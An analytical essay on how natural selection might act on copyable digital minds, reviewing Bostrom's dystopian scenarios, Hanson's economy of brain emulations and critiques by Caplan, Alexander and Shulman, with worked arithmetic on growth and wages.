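# Evolutionary Competition Among Posthuman and Digital Minds: The Dystopian Scenarios and Their Critics

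## How selection would act on minds that can be copied

If minds became software, people or the minds themselves could copy them, edit them and set them to work in competition with one another. Several writers have argued that a population of such minds would evolve far faster than any population of animals, and that the kinds that came to predominate might lack much of what people now value, such as leisure, love, concern for the weak and perhaps consciousness. Critics have disputed nearly every step of that argument.

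In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued against what he called the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution will keep leading somewhere good because it has done so until now. He claimed that nobody has strong grounds for ruling out a disaster, though he did not predict one. Samuel Butler, who later wrote the novel *Erewhon*, had already raised the worry in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863. He treated machines as a form of life descended from the lever and the wedge, and suggested that they might one day supplant us.

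Much of the older writing is about one kind of digital mind, the emulation, which is a working software copy of a particular human brain. Bostrom calls it an upload, and the economist Robin Hanson calls it an "em". In the procedure Bostrom describes, technicians freeze a brain, slice it, scan the slices at high resolution and use image-processing software to rebuild a three-dimensional map of the neurons, their connections and the strength of each connection. A large enough computer then runs the map, using models of how the basic elements behave. The technology is hypothetical, but if it worked, an emulation would not age, its owner could keep backups, and faster hardware would make it think faster. In *The Future of Humanity*, a 2009 book chapter, Bostrom imagines an upload that lives through a year of experience in an hour. The important property for evolution is that a copy would start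 with everything the original knew and so need no childhood.

### The conditions for natural selection

Natural selection is a change in a population that occurs when its members vary, pass their traits on, and multiply at different rates because of those traits. The standard statement of these conditions comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. His paper *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduces Darwin's scheme to three principles: individuals differ in form, physiology and behaviour (variation); different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments (differential fitness); and parents resemble their offspring in how much each contributes to later generations (heredity). While all three hold, the population will change. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls Lewontin's summary perhaps the most commonly cited, though he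 also offers two new formulations.

The list does not mention genes. Lewontin said explicitly that heredity requires only a correlation between parent and offspring, which culture can supply as well as chromosomes can. The process does not need a living organism either. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA molecules in a solution with the raw materials and the enzyme for copying them. Copying errors produced mutants, some of which were copied faster. When the experimenters added a substance that interferes with RNA synthesis, the original molecule doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0. At those rates, if the two start in equal numbers, the mutant outnumbers the original about 42,000 to one after an hour. Without the interfering substance, both doubled every minute and the mutant had no advantage.

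Fitness is the rate at which a type multiplies relative to its rivals in a particular environment, and it doesn't measure worth. Lewontin gives tumours as one example of natural selection. Cells that have escaped the normal controls divide rapidly and crowd out the healthy tissue they depend on.

Emulations would satisfy the heredity condition better than any organism does, since a copied file carries over acquired skills and habits along with inborn temperament. Variation is a less simple matter. A thousand identical copies give selection nothing to work on. The differences would have to come from the people whose brains were scanned, from what each copy lived through afterwards, and from deliberate editing. Given some such differences, and given that some copies attract more copying than others, Lewontin's conditions hold for emulations. (Whether they hold for AI systems of the present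 kind is a separate matter, and a premise of Dan Hendrycks's argument that selection favours selfish AI.)

### How fast a small advantage spreads

Suppose that two types of mind differ in nothing but their rate of growth. One multiplies by 5% per period and the other by 4%, and the faster type starts as 1% of the population. The odds of meeting it, that is, the ratio of its numbers to those of its rival, begin at 1 to 99. Each period multiplies the odds by 1.05/1.04, or about 1.0096. The faster type reaches half the population when these small multiplications have made up the factor of 99:

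t = ln 99 / ln(1.05/1.04) ≈ 480 periods.

For most of that time little seems to happen. The faster type has only 9% of the population after 240 periods, 50% after 480, 91% after 720 and 99% after 960. Growing from 1% to 50% takes about sixteen months if a period is a day, but nearly five centuries if it is a year, during which many other events may interfere.

The time needed grows only with the logarithm of the better type's initial disadvantage. A type that starts as one in a million is ten thousand times rarer than one that starts as one in a hundred, but it needs only three times as long, about 1,440 periods. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, the economists Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao (2026) prove a version of this rule for populations that suffer random shocks. They show that the time the better type needs, on average, is at least the logarithm of its initial disadvantage,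 divided by its advantage in growth.

The slower type in this example grows about 150-million-fold over the 480 periods, but its share of the population shrinks. Lewontin makes the same point with two strains of bacteria that have more broth than they can consume. If their division times differ, selection occurs even without scarcity. Scarcity makes the result harsher because, in a population of fixed size, the slower type can lose share only by losing members.

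The calculation assumes that the one-point advantage lasts, but often it would not. A type may do well while it is rare and badly once it is common. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and Lewontin thought it "may even be the rule". Where it operates, the faster type can stop spreading well short of a takeover.

### Copying and the Malthusian state

In a Malthusian state, population grows until income per head is just enough to keep each member running. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that the poor could never permanently escape this state, because any improvement in their lot would mean more surviving children to feed. Over the past two centuries, however, average income has risen. In his 2009 chapter, Bostrom explains that the economy has grown faster than the population. The world economy had been growing by about 3% a year over three decades, and population by just over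 1%. At those rates, average income doubles in about 35 years.

Human biology helps limit population growth. A couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes about 15 years to mature. Emulations face neither limit, and Bostrom thinks their population could double in "days or less". Suppose the emulations double daily while the economy doubles monthly, an unprecedented rate for an economy. After thirty days there would be 2³⁰ times as many minds but only twice as much output, so income per head would have fallen by a factor of 2²⁹, about 537 million.

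No real population would get that far, since every copy needs a computer to run on, but the arithmetic shows how quickly it would reach its limit. If each mind began with a thousand times the income it needed to cover its hardware and power, the surplus would be gone in a little over ten days. From then on the population could grow only as fast as the economy did. Bostrom adds that a welfare programme could not prevent this, because a state that guaranteed every upload a minimum income and let all of them copy themselves freely would soon be bankrupt, however quickly its economy grew. The conclusion depends on free copying. If copying were limited, the population would not have to outgrow the economy.

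Bostrom argues that expansion into space would supply enough room only for a while. Even if colonists spread in every direction at the speed of light, the volume they occupied would grow with the cube of the elapsed time, whereas unrestrained reproduction is exponential. The volume's annual growth rate would be 3/t, where t is the number of years since departure, or about 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.0003% after a million. After three centuries, a population growing by 1% a year would be growing faster than the volume it occupied.

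Hanson reaches a similar limit by considering income. In *This is the Dream Time*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he supposes that income doubles only once a century. Over a million years it would grow by a factor of 10³⁰⁰⁰, but our galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. The comparison assumes a ceiling on how much value anyone can draw from an atom. Such a ceiling is hard to deny, though nobody knows where it lies. An end to economic growth would not by itself make anybody poor. Population would also have to keep growing after the economy slowed, so both Hanson and Bostrom have to explain why the low birth rates of rich countries should not last.

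### Why the present is a poor guide

Bostrom argues that modern people are badly adapted to the modern world, in the narrow sense that they leave far fewer descendants than they could. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity. Hardly anyone does, because evolution gave our ancestors a desire for sex and an attachment to children, which were enough before contraception, but no great desire for reproductive success itself. Couples in rich countries have well under the number of children they could support. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium because human dispositions evolved under conditions that no longer hold, and selection has not had time to adapt them to current ones.

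If technology and society stayed as they are, he expects it would catch up. People might evolve an aversion to birth control or a direct wish for large families, and cultural change could have the same effect sooner than genetic change. His example is the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control and whose women have nine children on average. Many Hutterites leave, which weakens the heredity that selection requires, but the sect has kept growing. With nine children per couple, a group grows as long as more than two of the nine stay and raise families of their own, so only a very high rate of defection would stop its growth.

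Hanson, who also cites the Hutterites, along with the Hmong and the Mormons, calls the present a "dream time", a brief period in which wealth protects people from the consequences of beliefs and values that do not help them to survive or multiply. He argues that our remote ancestors lived near subsistence and behaved adaptively, and that our remote descendants will do so again "unless strong central controls prevent it". His forecast is much the same as Bostrom's, but unlike Bostrom he does not regard it as a tragedy, since he expects the descendants to be "basically happy". He has worked out at length what copies would earn and how they would live in an economy of brain emulations.

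One reader commented on the post that it is unreasonable to assume universal freedom to reproduce, because whoever is in charge will restrict reproduction wherever it starts to cause them problems. This seems the right assumption to question. The fast-growing sects show that low fertility is not inevitable, but they are small and have grown inside states that had no reason to stop them. Hanson has since found a different fault in the essay. In *Dreamtime Drift*, written for its fifteenth anniversary, he says he had noticed how far selection pressure on cultures had weakened but had not thought much about how painful it might be to raise it again.

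### Selection and design

The discussion so far has covered only variation that arises without regard to its usefulness, as mutations do in organisms, and is sorted by selection afterwards. Digital minds would also have designers, who might be people or the minds themselves. Designers can look ahead, test a change before making it, and drop it if they dislike the result.

A second paper by the same economists, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), examines how much inherited learning speeds up adaptation. It models a population whose environment has changed, so that a new behaviour is now the best one. With selection alone, the population adapts only as the few members who already behave that way multiply. The rarer they are, the longer this takes, and if there are none the population never adapts, because the model leaves out mutation. With inherited learning, the speed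 of adaptation no longer depends on how many members start with the right behaviour. A lineage that closes a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation, and passes the gain on, halves its distance from the best behaviour in about seven generations, even if nobody had the right behaviour at the start. Adaptation is even faster when agents generate several variants of themselves and keep the best one for further learning.

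The ranking depends partly on how the model is built. The model assumes that every variant moves towards the right answer and that only the size of the step is random, so its results measure how much faster design is, but not whether designers know what to aim at. Lo and Zhao examine that question separately. When the test for choosing among variants has the wrong target, more search brings the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their measured performance keeps improving. Selection acts on what actually happens, so it can eventually correct the population, but perhaps slowly.

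Selection can still operate when designers use foresight. The designers supply the variants, and differences in growth determine which become common. A designer who sees that a fast-multiplying type of mind would be bad can decline to make it, but this prevents the type from arising only if every other designer also declines. In the example of the 5% and 4% growers, the faster type needed only a 1% initial share to become common.

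## Hanson's economy of brain emulations

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson supposes that engineers learn to copy a brain into software long before anybody understands how it thinks, so his scenario requires hardly any design. He compares this to porting a program to a new computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program if she knows its language. For a brain, the language is the behaviour of its small parts, such as cells and synapses. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) applies standard economics and social science to the society that such copies would form.

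The scenario also requires emulations to arrive before AI that can do most human work, since otherwise there would be little for them to do. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, Hanson reported that AI researchers with at least twenty years' experience typically told him their field had come 5 to 10% of the way to human ability over twenty years. At that pace, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries, while he thought emulation might take about one. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, objected in his *Book Review* for Slate Star Codex (2016) that Hanson had set aside surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, who generally expected human-level AI in less than fifty years, but had relied on a few enthusiasts to date emulation. Alexander added that engineers usually get a machine working before they understand the biology, as the Wright brothers did with an aeroplane that did not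 flap its wings. In 2016 researchers were still struggling to emulate a nematode worm.

Hanson's estimate for AI predates large language models and now looks wrong. His core economic argument still holds, since it concerns what happens when employers can copy a skilled worker for little more than the price of the hardware. Most of his detail about daily life does not, because it requires those workers to have human minds. Hanson made only modest claims for his analysis, expecting it to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held, and at least 10% after allowing for the chance that they would not.

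### How copying would lower wages

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who has become an emulation. She has no particular wish for more people like herself, but someone offers to pay for a copy. The copy would start with her skills but none of her possessions, so it would have to live mainly on what it earned. Hanson thinks the lawyer might agree if she thought that life would be worth living. If contract lawyers earned enough, she might agree even if the copy started in debt for its own hardware.

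The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Suppose that running a mind costs 10 units a year, that contract lawyers earn 100, and that the lawyer would find life worth living on 12. She will keep agreeing to copies until competition among them lowers the wage to 12. A rival who accepts 11 will then replace her copies with his own. The wage falls even if other lawyers keep insisting on 50, and those lawyers lose their jobs. Hanson's argument requires only somebody to lend money and a few willing lawyers, enough that they cannot conspire to hold the wage up. Because the wage is paid per piece of work rather than per hour, a lawyer who wants more to live on can still win if she works faster.

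If no emulation had the right training for a job, investors could lend copies the money to learn it. Hanson suggested in 1994 that copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job. By 2016 that number had grown, and Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* describes clans of billions of copies, all descended from about a thousand scanned brains.

Few productive people alive now would work for bare subsistence. Hanson grants that if values stayed fixed, their refusal would stop the fall in wages, but he expects selection to change which values are common. As wages dropped, the people who kept making copies of themselves would be those who value life even when it is hard, and a copy inherits its original's values far more exactly than a child inherits a parent's. Investors would speed this up by seeking the borrowers most likely to repay, who would be capable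 people with unusually extreme or pliable values.

Hanson expects the lasting lineages to be those whose values lead them to earn the highest long-run return on whatever they buy, whether that is another copy, a new skill or some leisure. Someone who copied herself wildly because she liked the idea would become numerous for a while, but her copies would then run short of money, so selection would not favour poverty for its own sake. Leisure would survive to the extent that it earned a return. Emulations would probably not raise children, since an adult copy can work at once.

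Hanson also expects emulations to become relaxed about deletion. A copy might have the chance to take on a venture that usually fails, and failure would leave it unable to pay for its hardware, so it would have to stop running. A person who regards stopping as no worse than forgetting a party because she was drunk will accept, and over many such ventures her lineage will outgrow that of someone who regards it as death and declines.

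The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's and the most persistent critic of the book, accepts its argument about wages. In an Econlib post he calls the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological human beings, but says that it "finally comes into its own" once we can copy minds like software. He and Hanson also agree that ordinary humans could do very well. Their wages would fall too, but Hanson expects total wealth to rise, so people who owned shares or land could stop working and still get richer. People with only their labour to sell would need help from the state.

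### Speed, growth and working life

In 1994 Hanson assumed that running a brain at human speed takes 10¹⁵ instructions per second, and he used published designs for molecular-scale computers. On those assumptions, a body 7 mm tall, about 1/260 of human height, could hold a brain fast enough to control limbs that moved about 260 times as fast as ours. The body would consume 16 watts and glow in air. In his book, he estimates that a typical emulation would run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain, give or take a factor of four.

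Running an emulation faster requires more hardware and makes communication and travel seem slower to it. A signal takes a tenth of a millisecond to travel 30 km. To a mind running a thousand times faster than ours, that would seem like a tenth of a second, long enough to disturb a conversation, and an hour's flight would seem to last about forty days. Hanson therefore places the emulations in a few dense, hot cities.

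Hanson's most disputed figure is his estimate of growth. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, and he assumes that the emulation economy would double every month. His first argument is that once factories can make workers as well as machines, the whole economy could grow at something like the pace at which machines can reproduce themselves. Existing 3D printers can make about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took as long, a printer could reproduce itself in a week, and if it took ten times as long, in five weeks. His second argument is historical. Growth sped up enormously when farming replaced foraging and again when industry replaced farming, and another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time to between a week and a month.

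Caplan, reviewing *The Age of Em* for Econlib (2016), called monthly economic doubling its "single craziest claim". He argued that land, natural resources and regulation would all hold growth back, and that zoning laws alone might be enough to do so. He said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the present growth rate. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that people could have raised the same objections before farming or industry, and that his book mainly concerns what happens once people have overcome the obstacles. Caplan responded in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin* that each acceleration brings new obstacles. He put the chance of monthly doubling, given emulations, at one in a million at most.

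Odds of one in a million seem overconfident for an economy nobody has seen. But Hanson's evidence for a one-month doubling time is weak. Two earlier jumps are a small sample, and in *Caplan Debate Status* he describes each as more than fiftyfold. A fiftyfold jump would cut a 15-year doubling time to 3.6 months, while reaching one month would take a 180-fold jump. The printer example leaves out the supply of materials, energy and space, where Caplan expects delays. It is much safer to claim that growth would accelerate if factories could make workers than to predict any particular doubling time.

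The emulations would hardly notice the boom. Running at a thousand times human speed, they would experience 83 years in a month. An economy that doubled every month would therefore grow by about 0.8% per subjective year, more slowly than ours does now. Hanson made the general point in 1994, observing that interest rates would seem smaller to a fast mind.

Because copying is cheap and pay is low, Hanson expects employers to copy people in their prime, which he puts at a subjective age of 50 or more, and expects most emulations to be temporary copies that run for one short task. In studies of fatigue, mental performance falls by about 0.1% per minute of work and recovers by about 1% per minute of rest, so a worker needs a minute's break for every ten minutes worked. Workers also need breaks at least every hour or two. From this, Hanson concludes that many tasks would take about an hour, after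 which the employer could delete the tired copy instead of resting it.

Alexander describes a version of this in which one emulation spends every day on holiday. Each morning a firm makes a thousand copies of it, works them for twenty-four hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of almost unbroken leisure, but 99.9% of the firm's minds are at work.

The speed of emulations also affects human safety. Hanson hopes that emulations would leave human property alone because they would depend on the same laws and financial institutions, much as workers today do not rob the retired. Caplan replied that an emulation society would live through millennia in one human year, so even a 0.5% chance of expropriation per generation would add up to about 40% per human year. That figure requires about a hundred generations. If emulations ran a thousand times faster than humans and a generation lasted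 25 years, there would be forty generations and the risk would be 18%, which is still alarming. Hanson answered that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would happen after the emulation era, which he expects to last a year or two.

### Whether subsistence lives would be bad

Hanson does not regard this future as a dystopia. He reminds readers that almost every animal, and almost every human until a few hundred years ago, lived near subsistence, as a billion people still did when he wrote. Caplan objected that middle-class parents who learned that their child would be poor would not feel better on hearing that most of humanity had been poor too. Hanson replied that he had asked readers to keep the fact in mind, not to stop worrying. The history is still relevant, because anyone who thinks subsistence makes a life not worth living must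 think the same of most lives in human history.

Subsistence for a mind in a computer would mean earning just enough to pay for hardware, power and cooling. It would not be hungry, ill or dirty, and a virtual penthouse might cost little more to run than a virtual slum. Hanson adds that poverty hurts less when nearly everyone is poor, because it carries no stigma. An emulation that could no longer compete might retire by running slowly. In Alexander's example, full speed costs $100 a year and the emulation has saved $10. At a thousandth of full speed it needs ten cents a year, which its savings would earn at 1% interest.

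Hanson also counts greater numbers as a gain. He calculated in 1994 that billions of small emulations could live in one high-rise building. If the value of a population is the sum of the value of its members' lives, a thousand modest but worthwhile lives could easily be better than one luxurious life that uses the same resources. Hanson argues that people who choose to make many poorer copies of themselves reveal that they prefer this to one rich life, as parents do when they accept the expense of children. Someone who cares about how well the average life goes, or who sees no benefit in creating extra people, will not count the larger total as an improvement.

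Alexander accepts that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to a world where people are happy to work eighteen hours a day because selection has favoured people who feel that way, but he objects anyway. *Brave New World* also has low crime, enough food and full employment, and readers still recognise it as a dystopia because they value more than material security. He wants to defend those values even if they are "provincial and arbitrary". In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that we already admire people who live for their work. Alexander held a demanding job as a psychiatrist and also wrote long essays, and Hanson cannot believe that only Alexander's few hours of leisure had any value.

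The comparison with Alexander helps Hanson less than he thinks, because Alexander chose his writing work for himself. The argument from choice also has a gap. Selection favours people who are willing to be copied at a low wage, so it would multiply both those who enjoy such a life and those who cling to existence however bad it is. The example of the holidaymaker's copies shows that remembered lives can also differ from actual ones, since nearly everyone remembers leisure but nearly all the days lived are working days. Whether the emulations would be happy therefore depends on which sort of mind works best, which is also the issue in the dispute about slavery.

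### Whether owners would breed docile slaves

Caplan argued that Hanson had drawn the wrong conclusion from his own premises. If employers can choose a tiny number of people to copy, Caplan thought they would choose the most "robot-like", people who work all the time and never complain. He also asked why owners would not use pain to motivate workers. Hanson had written that pain seems to be a poor motivator in advanced jobs, since employers today rarely hurt their workers. Caplan thought the simpler explanation was that free workers would quit.

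He later set out the argument in five steps on Bet On It:

1. Most people would not regard emulations as human, so the law would not protect them.
2. Humans would at first decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in.
3. Apart from morality and law, employers have only one selfish reason not to enslave workers, which is that they do not know how much each worker can do.
4. With emulations they would know, because they could test a few dozen copies under threat and hold all the others to the results.
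5. Since owners would have bred the emulations for docility, there would be little danger of revolt.

He concluded that a large majority of emulations would effectively be slaves "with little human personality". This does not trouble him, because he doubts that emulations would be conscious.

The fourth step is the most original. An owner who threatens to kill every slave whose output falls below the 90th percentile will have to kill nine in ten of them and lose their labour. If all the slaves are copies of one person whose limits the owner has measured, every copy can meet the standard, so the owner seldom has to carry out the threat. Caplan's evidence that terror can motivate difficult work is the Soviet nuclear programme, whose scientists feared execution and built the bomb quickly. He admits that this is one example and that Soviet and Nazi slave labour normally had low productivity,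 which he attributes to the camps existing mainly to crush enemies.

Hanson replied that the best guide to the emulations would be the few hundred most productive people in the world, and that threats don't get the best work out of such people. He reads the research on motivation as showing that pain works only for the most routine physical labour. Caplan also argued that docile slaves are more profitable than defiant ones because their owners need not spend money frightening them. Hanson answered in *My Caplan Turing Test* that docility would be worth breeding for only if slave rebellions were frequent and costly, in which case free workers would have an advantage. Docility also seems a poor trait for work that requires persuasion or initiative.

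Hanson's review of the history of slavery, *The Future of Slavery*, found that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, complained that the review was too quick and that some of its statements were wrong. The historical record may be of limited use in any case, because no slave owner could duplicate his best worker, as an owner of emulations could.

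Two of Hanson's other replies concern ownership. The first is that, since the first scans would destroy the brain, the first people scanned would have to be either volunteers who expected good treatment or murder victims. This protects the original at the time of the scan but not a file stolen later, and in 1994 Hanson himself warned that pirates might torture millions of stolen copies into working for them. He also argued that slavery would gain employers little, because a free emulation would already work for subsistence. This seems to me the better argument, though it holds only while copying is unrestricted. If a law limited copies and kept wages up, a slave's owner could keep the difference between the market wage and the cost of the hardware, which would make slavery more tempting.

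Caplan checked five random pages of *The Age of Em* and judged Hanson 80% wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson recounted and got 63%, or 31% excluding the disagreements that stem from Caplan's view of the emulations as robots. Whether emulations would be free or enslaved affects Hanson's predictions of comfortable retirements and copy clans that run their own affairs, but not the predicted fall in wages, since slaves would cost as much to run as free workers.

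### Whether emulations would stay human

Hanson supposes that engineers could make small "tweaks" to an emulated mind, comparable to the effects of psychiatric drugs, and he suggests that many productive emulations might accept one that suppressed sexual desire. Alexander expects this to happen almost at once and sees no reason for the editing to stop there. An emulation has no body to suffer side effects. An employer could apply a stimulant to only one region of the brain, test it on thousands of identical copies, and use backups to restore any that went mad. Workers might become unable to let their minds wander. If an employer also controlled the part of the brain that produces pleasure, he would have more power over the worker than a slave owner has over a slave.

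Alexander calls the endpoint of this process the Ascended Economy, an idea he takes from the philosopher Nick Land. In it, companies run by algorithms mine metal to build robots that mine more metal, and the economy grows without producing anything for anyone. He expects heavily edited emulations to become parts of such an economy and says they would no more fall in love "than an automobile would eat hay". He suspects that Hanson kept his characters human because readers, like science fiction film audiences, want stories about people.

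Hanson thinks Alexander underrates how useful human nature is. Workers who take breaks produce more, and this does not seem to be because breaks improve their motivation. A wandering mind notices problems and opportunities that someone focused on the task would miss. People who attend only to their task often lose out to colleagues who are better at office politics, and love and sex help hold alliances together. These traits evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, so Hanson expects engineers to repair and reuse them where possible.

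This reply works well for the early years, when nobody would know enough about the brain to replace its parts, but it gets weaker as engineers learn more. Hanson limits his claim to the "early em era" and offers no long-term assurance. One commenter on his reply noted that an emulation that did the same work with 10% less processing power could take over a whole industry, and its designers could live on the licence fees. At subsistence wages, even small efficiency gains would decide who survives. Daydreaming may be useful to a worker, but whenever someone found a way to remove it, it would last only if it was worth the processing power it used.

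### Groups of copies that sacrifice their members

Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that competition among emulations might be won by groups rather than individuals. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulations who are each ready to die for the group's shared aims, as worker bees are for the hive.

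Such a group could save a member's state at its most alert, start a fresh copy of that state for each short job and delete it afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour. The group could also give a million copies different kinds of training, keep the most successful one, delete the rest and repeat the process with copies of the winner. Finally, it could rely on its members, because it could produce any number of workers with the same known loyalties if each copy agreed to be deleted before experience changed its values.

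In the Malthusian state, even a modest advantage would be decisive. Suppose that an ordinary emulation produces 10 units a year and competition has raised the rent on its computer to 10. A superorganism whose members each produce 11 can bid nearly 11 for that computer, and the ordinary emulation can then no longer afford the hardware it needs to exist.

Shulman does not think willing recruits would be hard to find. In a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer took the opposite view. Someone who does not regard a copy's survival as their own might still volunteer, as soldiers do. A soldier who would die once for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her projects.

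In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that sharing values has greater drawbacks than Shulman allows. Evolution has produced close agreement within a single brain and a good deal within a small team, but much less within a nation. Copies that work at different jobs learn different things, and there may be no way to merge them afterwards. A group that keeps restarting from a single template loses most of what its members learned. Hanson thinks that property and contracts would secure most of the benefits anyway. An emulation would not need to be devoted to a group to agree, before its creation, that its life would end when it could no longer pay.

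The two views are closer than the exchange suggests. The gain from restarting a fresh worker requires only that copies accept deletion, and Hanson had argued in 1994 that selection would favour this attitude. He also grants that workers in the same trade would often be copies of one highly trained individual, so they would coordinate more easily. The remaining dispute is over how large such groups would become, and Hanson's point about lost learning is a good reason to doubt that one of them would absorb the whole economy. An individual who wants to go on living has poor prospects under either view.

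### What would change if copying were not free

Wages fall to subsistence in this scenario because any willing emulation can make another whenever the wage exceeds its minimum. The holders of the most valuable minds might want to prevent this. Hanson noted that a family of copies might want to centralise decisions about how many to make, to keep prices up, and Shulman expects a superorganism to hold back from excess copying for the same reason. If a few families controlled a trade and nobody outside could learn it, its wages might stay high. Hanson answers that high wages attract lenders, who will train somebody else's copies, so every capable mind would have to show the same restraint.

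Governments could try to limit copying. In 1994 Hanson recommended taxing uploads and copies rather than banning them, and giving the proceeds to those who would otherwise lose. In the lawyer example, a tax of 20 units a year would stop new copies from being made once the wage fell to 32. There would be fewer lawyers than without the tax, but each copy would still have 12 units to live on. Hanson concedes in a footnote that if copies count as people, this is a tax on the poor for the benefit of the relatively rich.

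Under a quota on contract lawyers, by contrast, the wage might stay at 50, and whoever held the permit would receive the surplus of 40 over the cost of hardware. An emulation that held its own permit could afford plenty of leisure. If an employer held it, the emulation might get no more than before. So a quota would not be enough to protect the workers unless they also owned their permits.

A ban would be difficult to enforce. Hanson expects that some people would copy in secret, and that without a world government or strong treaties a ban would only delay the technology until some country allowed it. He argues that delay would make matters worse, because computers would become cheaper and the first families of copies could then fill the labour market faster. Shulman adds that a country with strict rules might fall so far behind a permissive neighbour that it would have to abandon the rules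 or submit to that neighbour.

The strength of this last argument depends on the disputed growth rate. If the two economies started equal, and the permissive country's doubled every month while the strict country's doubled every two months, the permissive one would be 64 times as large after a year. But if Caplan is right that emulations would at most double the present growth rate, and the strict country kept growing as the world does today, the permissive economy would be about 5% larger after a year. The strict country would then have decades to negotiate a treaty.

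## Bostrom's outsourcers and joyless workers

Hanson expects early emulations to keep their human feelings, because at first nobody would know how to do without them. Bostrom looks at a later stage, when engineers or the minds themselves can take a mind apart and replace the pieces. His paper *The Future of Human Evolution*, drafted in 2001 and published in 2004, describes two ways evolution might keep producing complex and intelligent systems while everything people care about disappears. In one, no conscious beings are left. In the other, the survivors are conscious but do nothing except work. He returned to both in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), which concerns worlds where many powerful digital minds compete and none is in charge.

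### Minds assembled from bought parts

Bostrom imagines a market in which uploads outsource their mental work. An upload that is slow at arithmetic could send its sums to a better program instead of practising. One firm sells mathematics, another puts its customers' thoughts into words, and a third offers modules that read a customer's goals and manage its life more successfully than it could itself. The modules follow common standards, so a customer can plug in any of them. Each service makes the upload more productive but also replaces something it used to do, and eventually its goals may still be stored somewhere with nobody left who has them.

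Some uploads would refuse to outsource. Bostrom compares them to people who knit their own cardigans, which is pleasant but inefficient. If resources keep going to whoever is most efficient, these uploads would lose out. *Superintelligence* calls the possible result "a Disneyland with no children", a society that could be cleverer and more intricate than anything on Earth today yet contain no being whose welfare matters.

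The argument needs six premises, and they are of different kinds:

1. Minds can run as software. This is a guess about technology.
2. Mental functions come apart cleanly enough for one supplier's module to work inside another's mind. This is also an empirical guess.
3. Bought modules do better than the customer's own faculties, even after the cost of connecting them. So is this.
4. Neither the hollowed-out upload nor the network of modules around it is conscious. This is partly empirical and partly philosophical, since there is no agreed test.
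5. Nobody stops the more efficient arrangement from spreading. This is a political condition.
6. A world without conscious beings contains nothing that matters for its own sake. This is a value judgement, though a widely shared one.

Bostrom concedes that modules might not be interchangeable. A mathematics module may have to fit a particular language module, and both may have to fit whatever makes the decisions, in which case a buyer could hardly replace one without replacing them all. But he suspects that the human arrangement of faculties may be best only for minds made of neurons, if it is best at all. Designers not limited to neurons could try arrangements that no brain could support, and he sees no reason to expect the most competitive ones to resemble human minds.

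The value judgement also depends on whether humans survive. *Superintelligence 18*, a summary of the middle of the chapter for an online reading group, says that if unconscious minds *replaced* humans, Earth might have an advanced civilisation with nobody to benefit. If humans survived as the owners and customers of an unconscious workforce, that workforce would be a blessing, since it could do all the work without anyone suffering. However, the economy would not necessarily need those humans. The loop of metal and mining robots in Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) shows that trade is possible without consumers. But Alexander grants that the real economy is vastly more complex, and his example does little to explain how an economy that began by serving people would lose them.

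### Conscious minds with nothing but work

The second scenario drops the claim about consciousness. Bostrom lists things that people enjoy for their own sake, such as humour, love, games, art, dancing, conversation, philosophy, friendship and parenting. The dispositions behind them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but he asks why anyone should be confident that they will remain useful. Perhaps the fittest minds of the future will do nothing but repetitive labour aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Even if these minds were conscious, he thinks their world would still be radically impoverished.

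This scenario makes fewer assumptions about the structure of minds, since it requires neither interchangeable modules nor a theory of what makes a system conscious. It does rely on the empirical guesses that play, art and affection would not improve work enough to make up for the time they take, and that minds could lose the desire for them without becoming worse at their jobs. Competition must also be severe enough for the difference to matter, since people in a rich world with little pressure can keep their hobbies. Finally, the scenario depends on a value judgement that is much more open to dispute than the one about the outsourcers, because the workers may like their lives.

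Bostrom calls the losers in both scenarios eudaemonic agents. A eudaemonic agent keeps its consciousness and spends some of its resources on activities worth doing for their own sake. It need not be human, and it can be hardworking and ambitious. Its only disadvantage is that its rivals spend everything on whatever makes them multiply.

### What the scenarios are meant to prove

Bostrom is attacking confidence in progress and does not predict either world, so his guesses need only be plausible. Past progress is weak evidence against him. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, illustrates this in *Consciousness and Competition*, a November 2025 podcast interview by Forethought. He describes a process that produces small fish, then middle-sized fish, then big fish, each of which eats the smaller ones. A middle-sized fish can be glad that the process got as far as middle-sized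 fish and still want it to stop there.

Carlsmith adds that political and economic systems have competed in roughly the present way for only a few centuries, and that markets have served people partly because laws limit violence and people have money to spend. Anyone who infers from modern prosperity that competition is benign is relying on a short record from unusually favourable conditions.

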